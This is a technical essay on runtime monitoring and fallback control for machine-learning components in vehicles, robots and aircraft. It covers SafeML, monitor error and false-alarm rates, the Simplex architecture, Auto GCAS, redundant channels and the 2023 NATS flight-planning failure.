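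To decide whether a distance is suspiciously large, SafeML calculates a p-value:

p = (1/B) · Σ 1[ W(X*ᵦ, X_train) ≥ W(X̂, X_train) ]

Here X̂ is the new image, X_train is the set of training images, W is the distance, and each X*ᵦ is one of B random resamples. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so p is the share of resamples at least as far from the training images as the new image. Under the study's formula, an image counts as unreliable if p is 0.01 or less for any of the three colors, but according to a sentence next to the formula, p must be that low for all three.

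The Bayesian network takes in this flag, the predicted sign, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance measurement, which includes a consistency check between the leader's and the follower's figures. It outputs a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical state, the vehicle should switch to a simpler mode, such as a reduced form of adaptive cruise control.

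When speed and distance were normal and SafeML raised no flag, the network gave "fully safe" a probability of 42 percent and "critical ML failure" 4 percent. A SafeML flag raised the critical state to 54.08 percent, making it the most likely state even though speed and distance were still acceptable. The same readings always produce that figure because it follows from the probabilities built into the network, so it is not a detection rate. The result shows that a warning about the AI component can outweigh reassuring readings from everything else.

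There is much less evidence that the warnings are right. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list ten cases, and SafeML flagged eight of them. In six of the eight, the classifier had misread the sign, once reading an 80 km/h limit as 120. The other two flags were false alarms, which the team considers acceptable because the fallback is not disruptive.

The two unflagged cases are hard to interpret because the results table lists both signs as correctly read, but the text describes one of them as misread. If that sign was misread, the system relied on a wrong speed limit without any warning. The team acknowledges that SafeML occasionally misses failures but gives no rate. The study also cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because the team deliberately concentrated on images that the classifier had got wrong. As used here, SafeML compares only color values, so a small sticker over one digit of a well-lit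 sign might not change them enough to raise a flag.

### How many errors monitors catch

Two experiments from 2026 addressed questions the platooning study left unanswered. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a model that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's landing approach. One monitor uses position and attitude sensors to check that the aircraft is inside the approach zone the system was designed for. Another measures each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and rejects values that were rare in training. The third examines values near the network's last layer and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct detections.

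The test used 2,212 synthetic images. The results below are scaled to 1,000 images, and the model was wrong on about 202 of those.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach zone | 46 | 159 |
| Image appearance | 41 | 150 |
| Internal values | 40 | 66 |
| All three together | 97 | 311 |

The three monitors caught largely different errors, which is a good reason to combine them. Even so, more than half the errors got through, and about three out of four rejections were mistaken. The monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones would presumably improve these figures. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that present monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

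The team also degraded the images on purpose. Under the heaviest random noise, the model was wrong on 82 percent of the images, and the appearance monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which is the right outcome for a camera that has failed completely. A moderate "frosted" blur nearly doubled the model's error rate, to 39 percent, but the monitor caught only about one error in six, probably because the blur left the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

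Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied the missing-object problem in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They ran a widely used object detector on 2,693 everyday photographs, and it found 64.3 percent of the people in them. They then had various monitors reject photographs and counted the people the detector had found in the rest. Each monitor's threshold was meant to reject 5 percent of the photographs in which the detector had missed nobody.

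Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs raised the share of people found only slightly, to between 65.1 and 65.5 percent. The detector was missing people in ordinary scenes, not unfamiliar ones. The team's own monitor, trained on examples of the detector's misses, reached 84.5 percent. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision model. A simpler monitor trained on the same examples but using only the general-purpose model reached 69.1 percent, so the comparison seems to account for much of the gain.

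A monitor trained on failures is worse at catching failures unlike those in its training. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor raised the share of people found only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. Across six unfamiliar domains, which included this one but were mostly drawings, paintings and other artwork, the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. A designer who can collect examples of the model's mistakes should probably use them to train a monitor, and keep an unfamiliar-input monitor for conditions the examples don't cover. Running a second large vision model on every image also takes time, and the team leaves that delay for future work.

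### The time budget

An alarm is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. Suppose the AI component controlling a robot fails while a worker is walking toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second. Detecting the failure takes 0.1 seconds, switching to the fallback 0.05 and stopping the arm 0.35. The worker covers 0.8 meters in those 0.5 seconds, so the worker and robot must be at least that far apart when the failure begins. A real calculation would also add the robot's movement toward the worker and a margin for measurement error.

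If the monitor checks ten times a second and, to avoid false alarms, waits for five bad results in a row, detection takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1. The total rises to 0.9 seconds and the separation to 1.44 meters.

The fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the earliest possible harm. If the worker is 1.2 meters away when the robot fails, that interval is 0.75 seconds. Stopping the robot after one bad result leaves 0.25 seconds to spare, but waiting for five stops it 0.15 seconds too late.

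The budget starts when the failure begins, which may be well before anything measurable changes. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) reviewed 1,500 simulated runs of robot arms frame by frame and marked when each failing robot first went off course. Earlier detectors were trained on runs labeled only as successes or failures, so the normal start of a failed run counted as part of the failure. In the paper's examples, such a detector raised its alarm too early or too late.

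Training the team's detector on a small number of marked runs helped with two of the three robot control models. On new tasks, the better version of the detector scored 90.5 and 85.8 for those two models at telling failing moments from normal ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For the third model it scored only 66.5, slightly below an older detector. A monitor that works well with one AI component may therefore need retesting when the component changes.

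Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether alarms come early enough to save the task. They saved the state of simulated robots at regular points, then returned to each point and tried different responses. One control model had 66 failed runs. In 14 of them, there was at least one saved point from which the robot had a roughly even or better chance of succeeding if it carried on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, may release its grip and pulls back, raised this number to 34. In those 34 runs, the last such point came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor that looked for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

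Poor monitoring only partly explains the late alarms. Alarms at random moments would also have come too late in about 73 percent of the recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often disappeared early. A fail-safe also doesn't have to save the task. An alarm at step 133 may come too late to recover a dropped block but early enough to stop the arm before it hits somebody.

### The false-alarm problem

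Continuous monitoring involves so many checks that even a tiny error rate can produce frequent false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it gives one false alarm per million checks, it will give one about every 28 hours. If the AI component really fails once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 false alarms for each real failure. Operators who have dealt with hundreds of false alarms are likely to doubt the real one, and stopping the system on a false alarm can itself cause harm.

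The calculation assumes that checks are independent, but consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so two seconds of sun glare can produce 20 false results in a row. The long-run average would still be 360 false results for each real failure, but if they always came in runs of 20, the robot would stop only 18 times.

Independence matters even more when a second check is used to confirm the first. Glare that causes one false result will probably cause the next, so false alarms will be far more frequent than independent checks would imply. If the checks were independent, two false results in a row would have a probability of one in a trillion, or about one false alarm in 28 million hours. Repeating a check filters out momentary glitches, such as a corrupted message, but does little against causes that persist. A check by a different kind of sensor is usually better confirmation.

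Measured false-alarm rates are far higher than one in a million, and they can exceed the rate a monitor was calibrated to. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calibrated one monitor to raise false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, but the rate was 26.5 percent on tasks not used in the calibration.

They also worked out how many false alarms a robot can afford when each alarm stops the run and starts it again. In slightly simplified notation, the break-even rate is:

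f* = [p / (1 − p)] · d · c · (T − t) / (Δ + C)

The figures below come from their test of the progress monitor and use one reset as the unit of cost:

- p is the share of runs that fail, 0.137.
- d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, 0.879.
- c is the cost of one time step, about 0.001.
- T is the length of a failed run, 220 steps, and t is the average step at which the alarm comes, 133.
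- Δ is the cost of a needless reset minus the time saved by cutting the run short, about 0.94.
- C is the average cost of completing a task with no monitor, 0.297.

The monitor would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1 percent. Its actual rate was 7.25 percent, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a perfect detector that recognized every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs. In the main tests, none of the monitors was shown to be better than having no monitor.

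That conclusion does not apply directly to safety, because every failure in the simulation was a run that reached its time limit, and the formula counts only time and resets. Catching a failure at step 133 saves the equivalent of about 0.09 resets. If it also prevented damage equivalent to five resets, the break-even rate would rise from 1 percent to about 35 percent. This is true even though C would also rise, to about 1.09, because the formula would now include the damage from failures without a monitor. A monitor that is a nuisance in a warehouse could therefore be well worth using in an operating room, if its alarms come in time to prevent the harm.

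Designers can also ease the conflict between speed and false alarms by making the first response milder. The National Academies recommend that a system slow down and gather more information when it is uncertain about what is ahead. In the robot example, one bad result could trigger a slowdown, and five in a row could trigger a full stop. If the slower arm needs only 0.1 seconds to stop, the total time falls from 0.9 to 0.65 seconds and the separation falls from 1.44 to 1.04 meters. This works only if the surrounding system can slow the arm without help from the AI component.

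## Handing control to a simpler, verified controller

To slow or stop a machine without the AI component, the surrounding system needs its own controller. The best-known way to provide one is the Simplex architecture. The AI component runs the machine in normal conditions, a much simpler controller that engineers have proved safe can take over, and a monitor selects which of the two has control.

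The system repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The AI component and the simple controller each work out a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the AI component's command would lead to.
4. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the AI component's command goes to the motors. If not, the simple controller's command goes instead.
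5. Once the simple controller has brought the machine well back within its limits, the monitor can return control to the AI component.

This monitor checks the state of the machine rather than the model, so it doesn't have to determine whether the model has failed, which failure detectors often get wrong. It switches to the simpler controller whenever the machine nears a state it can't recover from, even if the cause is a silent model failure. It still needs a watchdog for a crashed model, which sends no commands.

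### From industrial software to aircraft

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s (see *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). Simplex let engineers try new control software on equipment that would otherwise be too dangerous to experiment with, because the old program stood by while the new one ran.

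Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrated it with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a short check tests the result. If the check fails, a slow but verified program sorts the list again. An error in the fast program therefore slows the sorting but never produces a wrong list. In a doctoral thesis supervised by Sha, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Steering is harder to check than sorting because nobody can tell from a single steering command whether it is right, so the monitor has to examine where the command would lead.

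In aviation, the same idea is called run-time assurance. ASTM International describes it in F3269, a standard practice for aircraft functions too complex to verify in the usual way. A safety monitor watches the complex function and switches to a recovery function when the aircraft nears a set limit. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since applied run-time assurance to flight control and spacecraft. The paper proposes a similar arrangement for teams of AI agents that do engineering work.

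Interest in Simplex has grown as AI models have become larger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. Mathematical proof does not scale to models that large, and a high benchmark score does not show that the whole machine will fail safely.

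### The recoverable set

The monitor needs to know the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can bring the machine back without an accident on the way:

R = { x₀ | if x(0) = x₀, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0, and x(t) → x* }

Here x(t) is the machine's state at time t with the simple controller in charge, S is the set of safe states, and x* is the controller's target state, such as driving straight along the middle of the lane.

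Engineers can rarely calculate R exactly, so they look for a smaller set that certainly lies inside it. They usually use a Lyapunov function, V(x), which behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. It is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the simple controller is in control, so a machine that starts with V(x) below some value c stays below c. If every state with V(x) < c is safe, the simple controller can recover from all of them.

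For example, suppose a drone flying down a corridor must stay within 1 meter of the center line. Let *e* be its distance to the right of the line in meters and *v* its speed to the right in meters per second. The simple controller accelerates the drone sideways at −(e + v) meters per second squared. One suitable function is:

V = 1.5e² + ev + v²

Under the simple controller, V changes at a rate of −(e² + v²), so it falls unless the drone is on the line with no sideways motion. The largest region of this shape that fits within the 1-meter limits is V < 1.25.

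If the drone is 0.6 meters to the right and drifting right at 0.4 meters per second, V is 0.94 and the simple controller can recover. If it is drifting right at 0.6 meters per second from the same position, V is 1.26, just outside the region. If it is moving left at 0.6 meters per second, V is only 0.54, because the drone is already on its way back.

The monitor must switch before the machine leaves the region, so it tests the next state instead of the present one. It leaves the AI component in control only while:

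V( f(x, u) ) < c

Here f(x, u) is the predicted state at the next check if the machine is now in state x and carries out command u. Suppose the AI component commands the drone that is 0.6 meters out and drifting right at 0.4 meters per second to accelerate to the right at 3 meters per second squared. At the next check, 0.1 seconds later, V would be 1.59, so the monitor has to reject the command even though the drone's present state is fine.

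Returning control at the same threshold could make the system switch rapidly between controllers, so designers usually wait until V has fallen well below c.

None of this requires analyzing the neural network, since V describes the machine under the simple controller. This is a large practical advantage because, as *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out, a Lyapunov function is not easy to find for a learned controller.

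### When a car has to switch

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller can be an emergency brake. Suppose the car is traveling at 20 meters per second, the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at 5 meters per second squared. The distance it needs is:

d = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 meters

The monitor must switch by the time the gap falls to 50 meters. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 meters between checks, so it should switch at any reading below 52 meters. If the AI component might be accelerating at 3 meters per second squared, the threshold rises to about 53.4 meters.

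Braking in the lane isn't always enough in traffic, because other vehicles are moving and the best escape may involve steering. Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff developed a method that plans an escape in advance. In each planning cycle, the software works out every position that other road users could reach without breaking the traffic rules. It then takes the next short stretch of the AI component's intended path and looks for a fail-safe trajectory, a route that avoids all those positions and leads from the end of that stretch to a safe stop. If it finds one, the car may drive the new stretch. If it doesn't, or if no new plan arrives in time, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

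The car always has a stored, verified path to a stop, provided that it started with one and other drivers follow the rules. This is useful in a complete failure because the car doesn't have to plan an escape after its planner has stopped working. It still needs working brakes, steering and some way to follow the path.

Zheng and colleagues found in their review that designers increasingly use a related method, branching plans, to deal with uncertainty about what other people will do. At a junction, the planner might prepare one path in case an oncoming car turns across the road and another in case it yields. Both paths begin with the same stretch, so the car can see what the other driver does before choosing between them.

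### Simplex with neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, each controlled by a neural network. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, separated the network, which ran under Linux, from the critical components: the simple controller, the monitor and the connection to the motors. The network's commands could therefore reach the motors only through the monitor.

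This separation matters because the software that runs neural networks is large, open to attack and unpredictable in its timing. If the Linux side freezes, the other side can keep working. But both sides share a chip, so a hardware fault or power cut could stop them together, and only duplicated hardware would protect against that.

The pendulum was a rod that a motor had to keep upright by swinging a horizontal arm. Its state, x, consisted of two angles and two speeds. The team approximated the recoverable set with the largest ellipsoid they could fit, written xᵀPx < 1, where P is a four-by-four matrix. The monitor switched to the simple controller when xᵀPx reached 1 and gave control back once that value fell below 0.1.

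When someone gave the rod a hard push, the network drove it toward falling. The simple controller took over and rebalanced it, and the network then resumed control. The motor needed a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 round trips to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, which left almost no margin. Calculating xᵀPx took less than half a microsecond.

To save time, the team tested only the present state and did not predict the next one. They argue that their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they saw no harm from the shortcut. To check the ellipsoid, they simulated states along its edge while varying the model's physical values by 5 percent. The simple controller recovered from every state they tried, though they acknowledge that such sampling cannot guarantee the result.

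The rover drove along a 20-meter laboratory course with two turns. Its monitor used lidar to measure the distance to the nearest walls and obstacles, instead of using a Lyapunov function, and applied three zones. As the rover got closer, its speed limit fell to 1.5 meters per second and then to 1. In the innermost zone, it stopped and waited for a person to approve a restart. The team found the limits by experiment because the rover's wheels slipped on the floor.

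They then tried to defeat the safeguards. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved along the corridor but reached the end because the zones limited its speed near the walls.

Both tests are demonstrations on small machines, with no failure rates reported, and the pendulum did not need a neural network. Three of the seven researchers also list an affiliation with the company that makes the hypervisor. To provide the protection, the safe side took one of four processor cores for the pendulum and two of four for the rover. Dividing the rover's sensors and ports between the two sides also complicated its design.

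### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The strongest evidence from everyday service comes from fighter jets, where a human pilot is the capable but unproven controller. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA. According to AFRL, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to scan the area around the aircraft's projected path, and begins an automatic recovery at the last instant. That recovery, a pull-up, serves as the simple controller, and the monitor keeps checking whether a pull-up would still clear the ground.

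During a training flight in Arizona in May 2016, an F-16 pilot lost consciousness and Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft. The system did not need to detect pilot failure, because its monitor only had to compare the aircraft's path with the ground. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that the pilot later visited the engineers who developed the technology.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is the highest official count, up from the 10 aircraft and 11 pilots AFRL reported in 2021. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives a figure of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither that figure nor AFRL's higher count is dated. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent, in which a pilot flies a working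 aircraft into the ground.

These figures come from the system's operator and its maker. A count of saves also doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, an unconscious pilot in a diving jet has little other chance of survival, so it is reasonable to credit the system with most of these saves.

However, the conditions were unusually favorable. The ground doesn't move, the Air Force has maps of it, and engineers know precisely how an F-16 pulls up. A car's monitor has to deal with pedestrians and cyclists who aren't on any map.

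Auto GCAS also had to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. Waiting until the last instant avoids interrupting the pilot needlessly, but it leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

### When the machine does not match the model

A proof about the simple controller covers only the machine and conditions in the engineers' equations. The car in the earlier example switches at 50 meters because its brakes can slow it at 5 meters per second squared. On a wet road where they can slow it at only 4, the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 meters per second (32 kilometers per hour), even though the monitor followed its rule exactly.

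Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well, but that a physical failure can change how the machine responds, so the original design may no longer work. They proposed an extended architecture for cases in which software and hardware fail together.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how far a real robot can depart from its model. Their wheeled robot, meant for jobs such as delivering parcels, had to stay within 1 meter of a planned path. The team deliberately reversed the main controller's steering and relied on the monitor to switch to a simple path-following controller. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 meters of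 the path.

Looking one step ahead was far too little on the physical robot. The team repeated the test on circular paths, having the monitor look progressively further ahead. The table totals the results across three path curvatures and three simple controllers.

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Times the simple controller took over | Violations of the 1-meter limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
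| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 meters |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 meters |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 meters |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 meters |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A more realistic simulation had suggested that 0.5 seconds would be enough, which was nearly right. Looking further ahead made the robot safe in these tests, but the team found how far to look by trial and error. The formal proof therefore no longer accounts for the whole safety margin, and a heavier load or slippery pavement might require a different margin. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in the proof.

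### The simple controller has to see

An emergency brake works only if the system can detect obstacles. On the rover, Nesti and colleagues gave the safe side only lidar, because lidar readings can be interpreted without a learned model. Only the neural network used the camera. This worked in a corridor, where anything close by was worth avoiding.

For cars, Sha and several colleagues developed Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar program backs up the AI component's obstacle detection. Its guarantee has a simple form. The program will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies:

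y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 meters, the system would be guaranteed to detect a half-meter obstacle only within 30 meters. With the brakes from the earlier example, the car's top provably safe speed would then be 15 meters per second, the fastest it can go and still stop in that distance. Better brakes or a better sensor would raise this limit, but a better AI component would not.

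The guarantee has large gaps. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues build on this design in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). They assume that every sensor works and every obstacle stands still, though they note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which covers some highway driving. The guarantee does not cover a child running into the road or a lidar unit covered in mud. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that a guard for a self-driving car may need AI of its own, and that worry therefore still applies on most city streets.

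### Switching too often

A cautious monitor also takes control away unnecessarily. In the drone example, when the drone is 0.6 meters from the line, the rule switches to the simple controller at an outward speed of 0.59 meters per second. Calculating the drone's actual motion shows that the simple controller could still keep it within 1 meter of the line at outward speeds of up to about 1.1 meters per second. The rule switches early because the region V < 1.25 is a safe approximation that leaves out many recoverable states.

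Jäger and colleagues reduce this caution by matching the region to the road ahead. Before the robot drives, they divide possible path curvatures into narrow bands. For each band, they calculate which states the simple controller can recover from, which takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the controller. While driving, the robot estimates which bands it is about to meet and accepts only states that are recoverable in all of them:

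A(now) = the intersection of A(k) over every band k ahead

On a gentle curve, the robot can ignore the bands for sharp bends, so the accepted region grows. The heavy calculation is done in advance, and each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle. The method depends on a correct estimate of the curvature. Averaging over a long stretch of path can hide a sharp bend, and the monitor may then accept a state it should reject.

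The team also gave the robot two simple controllers, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that gets the robot back on its path sooner. In the simple simulation, using both let the main controller drift an average of 0.44 meters before the switch, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 meters when using only one. The gain was modest, and all three violations on the real robot at 0.5 seconds occurred when it used both.

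The last test used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the simple controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. The robot stayed within 0.41 meters of its path. Three runs are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that the monitor can keep a learned controller within bounds without interfering constantly.

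Bansal and colleagues try to reduce needless braking by letting the safety side use some of the AI component's output, which safety standards normally forbid. Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for an object beside the road. In Synergistic Simplex, the AI component supplies the lane boundaries, so the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane.

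The team tested this in a driving simulator by making the AI component miss a stationary obstacle. They ran each system ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighboring lane.

| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Trips completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI component alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
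| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither Simplex version completed a trip with the obstacle in the car's lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. In a different simulator, the safety side reported the missed obstacle to the planner and let it try to find a way around. The car then completed 29 of 39 trips.

Bansal and colleagues prove that borrowing the lane boundaries preserves the original guarantee as long as lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. The guarantee covers only cases in which obstacle detection alone fails. If both fail, the new design, Synergistic Simplex, is riskier than the old one, Perception Simplex. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error misleads the car directly, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety side. The chance of a dangerous action is then *f*₁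 for Perception Simplex and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ for Synergistic Simplex. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, that chance is 20 percent for Perception Simplex, 56 percent for Synergistic Simplex and 92 percent for the AI component alone.

How much this matters depends on how often the two outputs fail together. In the tested car, a single neural network produced both from the same camera and lidar data, so one cause, such as a corrupted model file, could easily spoil both. The experiments were run assuming correct lane detection, so they don't measure this risk. Borrowing lane information seems a reasonable tradeoff where needless braking is a hazard and the information comes from a separate system, but it is harder to justify when the same network supplies everything.

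### Commands that are safe but wrong

A command can pass every collision check and still defeat the purpose of the trip. A delivery vehicle might skip a stop, enter a closed area or take a detour that leaves it without enough fuel to finish. Ordinary Simplex allows all of these actions because the vehicle remains in a recoverable state.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) have the monitor simulate the next stretch of driving before the vehicle carries out a high-level command. The monitor checks whether the vehicle would stay safe and could still complete its mission. If either check fails, a fallback controller slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

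Tests of the idea used a simple highway simulator with faults in the commands, with 108 runs for each method. Missions succeeded in 44 percent of runs both with no protection and with ordinary Simplex, which detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor raised success to 73 percent and cut the share of runs in which the vehicle entered a restricted area from 31 to 15 percent. It also switched to the fallback about four times as often as ordinary Simplex did.

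More than a quarter of missions still failed. The monitor can reject a bad command, but its fallback only drives cautiously and does not produce a better plan. Designers also have to write down the mission's requirements in advance, which is easy for a list of stops and a fuel limit but much harder for an instruction such as "don't get in the way of the fire crew".

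## Backup channels for systems that cannot stop

A fallback that slows a vehicle and keeps it in its lane is enough only if the vehicle can soon stop. An aircraft over the ocean can't stop, and a car that loses its power steering on a fast bend needs it back within a fraction of a second. Such systems have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, so engineers usually build in more than one channel. Each channel is a path from sensors to motors that can do the job without the others.

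Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that civil aviation requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure of an aircraft. Their counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down because of a bad reading from one sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. The aircraft had a second sensor of the same kind, but the software used only one at a time.

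### Four ways to arrange the channels

| Arrangement | One channel dies | One channel is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main channel with a standby | The standby takes over | The error gets through unless a monitor catches it |
| Two channels that must agree | The pair stops | The pair stops, because nothing shows which channel is right |
| Two-out-of-three voting | The other two continue | The other two outvote it |
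| Main channel with a checker and a reduced backup | The backup takes over and does less | The backup takes over if the checker catches the error |

A standby is useful only if it works when the main channel fails. Suppose a standby breaks down once in 10,000 hours on average and technicians test it every 1,000 hours. Each fault then goes undetected for about 500 hours on average, so the standby is out of action about 5 percent of the time. Daily tests would cut that to about 0.1 percent.

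Two channels that must agree are good at catching errors, but the pair stops whenever they disagree. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair stops about once in 500, twice as often as a single channel would. Aircraft designers get around this by using two pairs. When the channels in one pair disagree, that pair shuts itself off and the other takes over.

With two-out-of-three voting, the system fails only if at least two channels fail together. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the chance is about 3*p*², or three in a million when *p* is one in 1,000. After one channel fails, the other two must agree, so the machine should move to a safe state. If an aircraft is three hours from landing and each remaining channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that another fails before landing is about one in 1,700.

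Voting also requires answers that the voter can compare, which is easy with altitude readings but hard with driving plans. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, both may be correct, and averaging them would steer the car into the obstacle. Designers therefore tend to have the channels vote on simpler questions, such as whether something is in the lane. The voter must be simple enough to verify, or engineers have to duplicate it too.

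The arrangement with a checker resembles Simplex, except that its backup has to continue the task. A car's backup might drive slowly to the next exit. This arrangement costs less than three full channels, and a backup built differently is less likely to share the main channel's design faults. However, the backup helps only if the checker detects that the main channel has failed, and monitors for AI components miss many errors.

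### The arithmetic of common causes

Take two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or the same programming mistake. The chance that both fail is then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Shared causes account for nearly all of these failures, so a third channel with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Even if only 1 percent of failures have a shared cause, the pair fails about once in 91,000 demands.

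The value of β is hard to establish. To show with 95 percent confidence that two channels fail together less than once in a million demands, a team would need about three million demands without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate independence at the levels critical systems need, although tests can support modest confidence in it or show that it is absent. They also see little reason to expect independence, because some situations are hard to interpret and every channel may get them wrong.

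### The UK air-traffic failure of August 2023

On August 28, 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest travel days of the year, the UK's air-traffic control company, NATS, lost its automatic flight-planning system. The system used no AI, and it had a standby. The best account is the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

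The system extracted the UK part of each flight's route and passed it to controllers. That morning it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit point. The first two candidates did not appear in the airline's original plan, so the software rejected them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did include DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

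The main system detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself so that it would not send bad data to controllers. The standby took over at once, received the same plan, made the same calculation and disconnected itself too. Both were offline about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, and were well protected against a fire or a broken computer. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so β was effectively 1 for a software fault triggered by a particular input. NATS and the software's maker, Frequentis Comsoft, told the review panel that the standby was mainly there for hardware failures.

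Staff could enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, which gave NATS time to restrict traffic, and the panel found no safety incidents caused by the failure. The disruption still affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

Restarting the system did not help because the troublesome plan stayed at the front of a queue. Only successful processing could remove it, so each reconnection sent it to the system again. NATS contacted the manufacturer after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes. NATS reports that automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., almost six hours after the failure.

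NATS defended the shutdown by arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. That is a reasonable argument for stopping the main system, but not for giving the same plan to an identical standby. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, in hindsight, the design should have prevented this.

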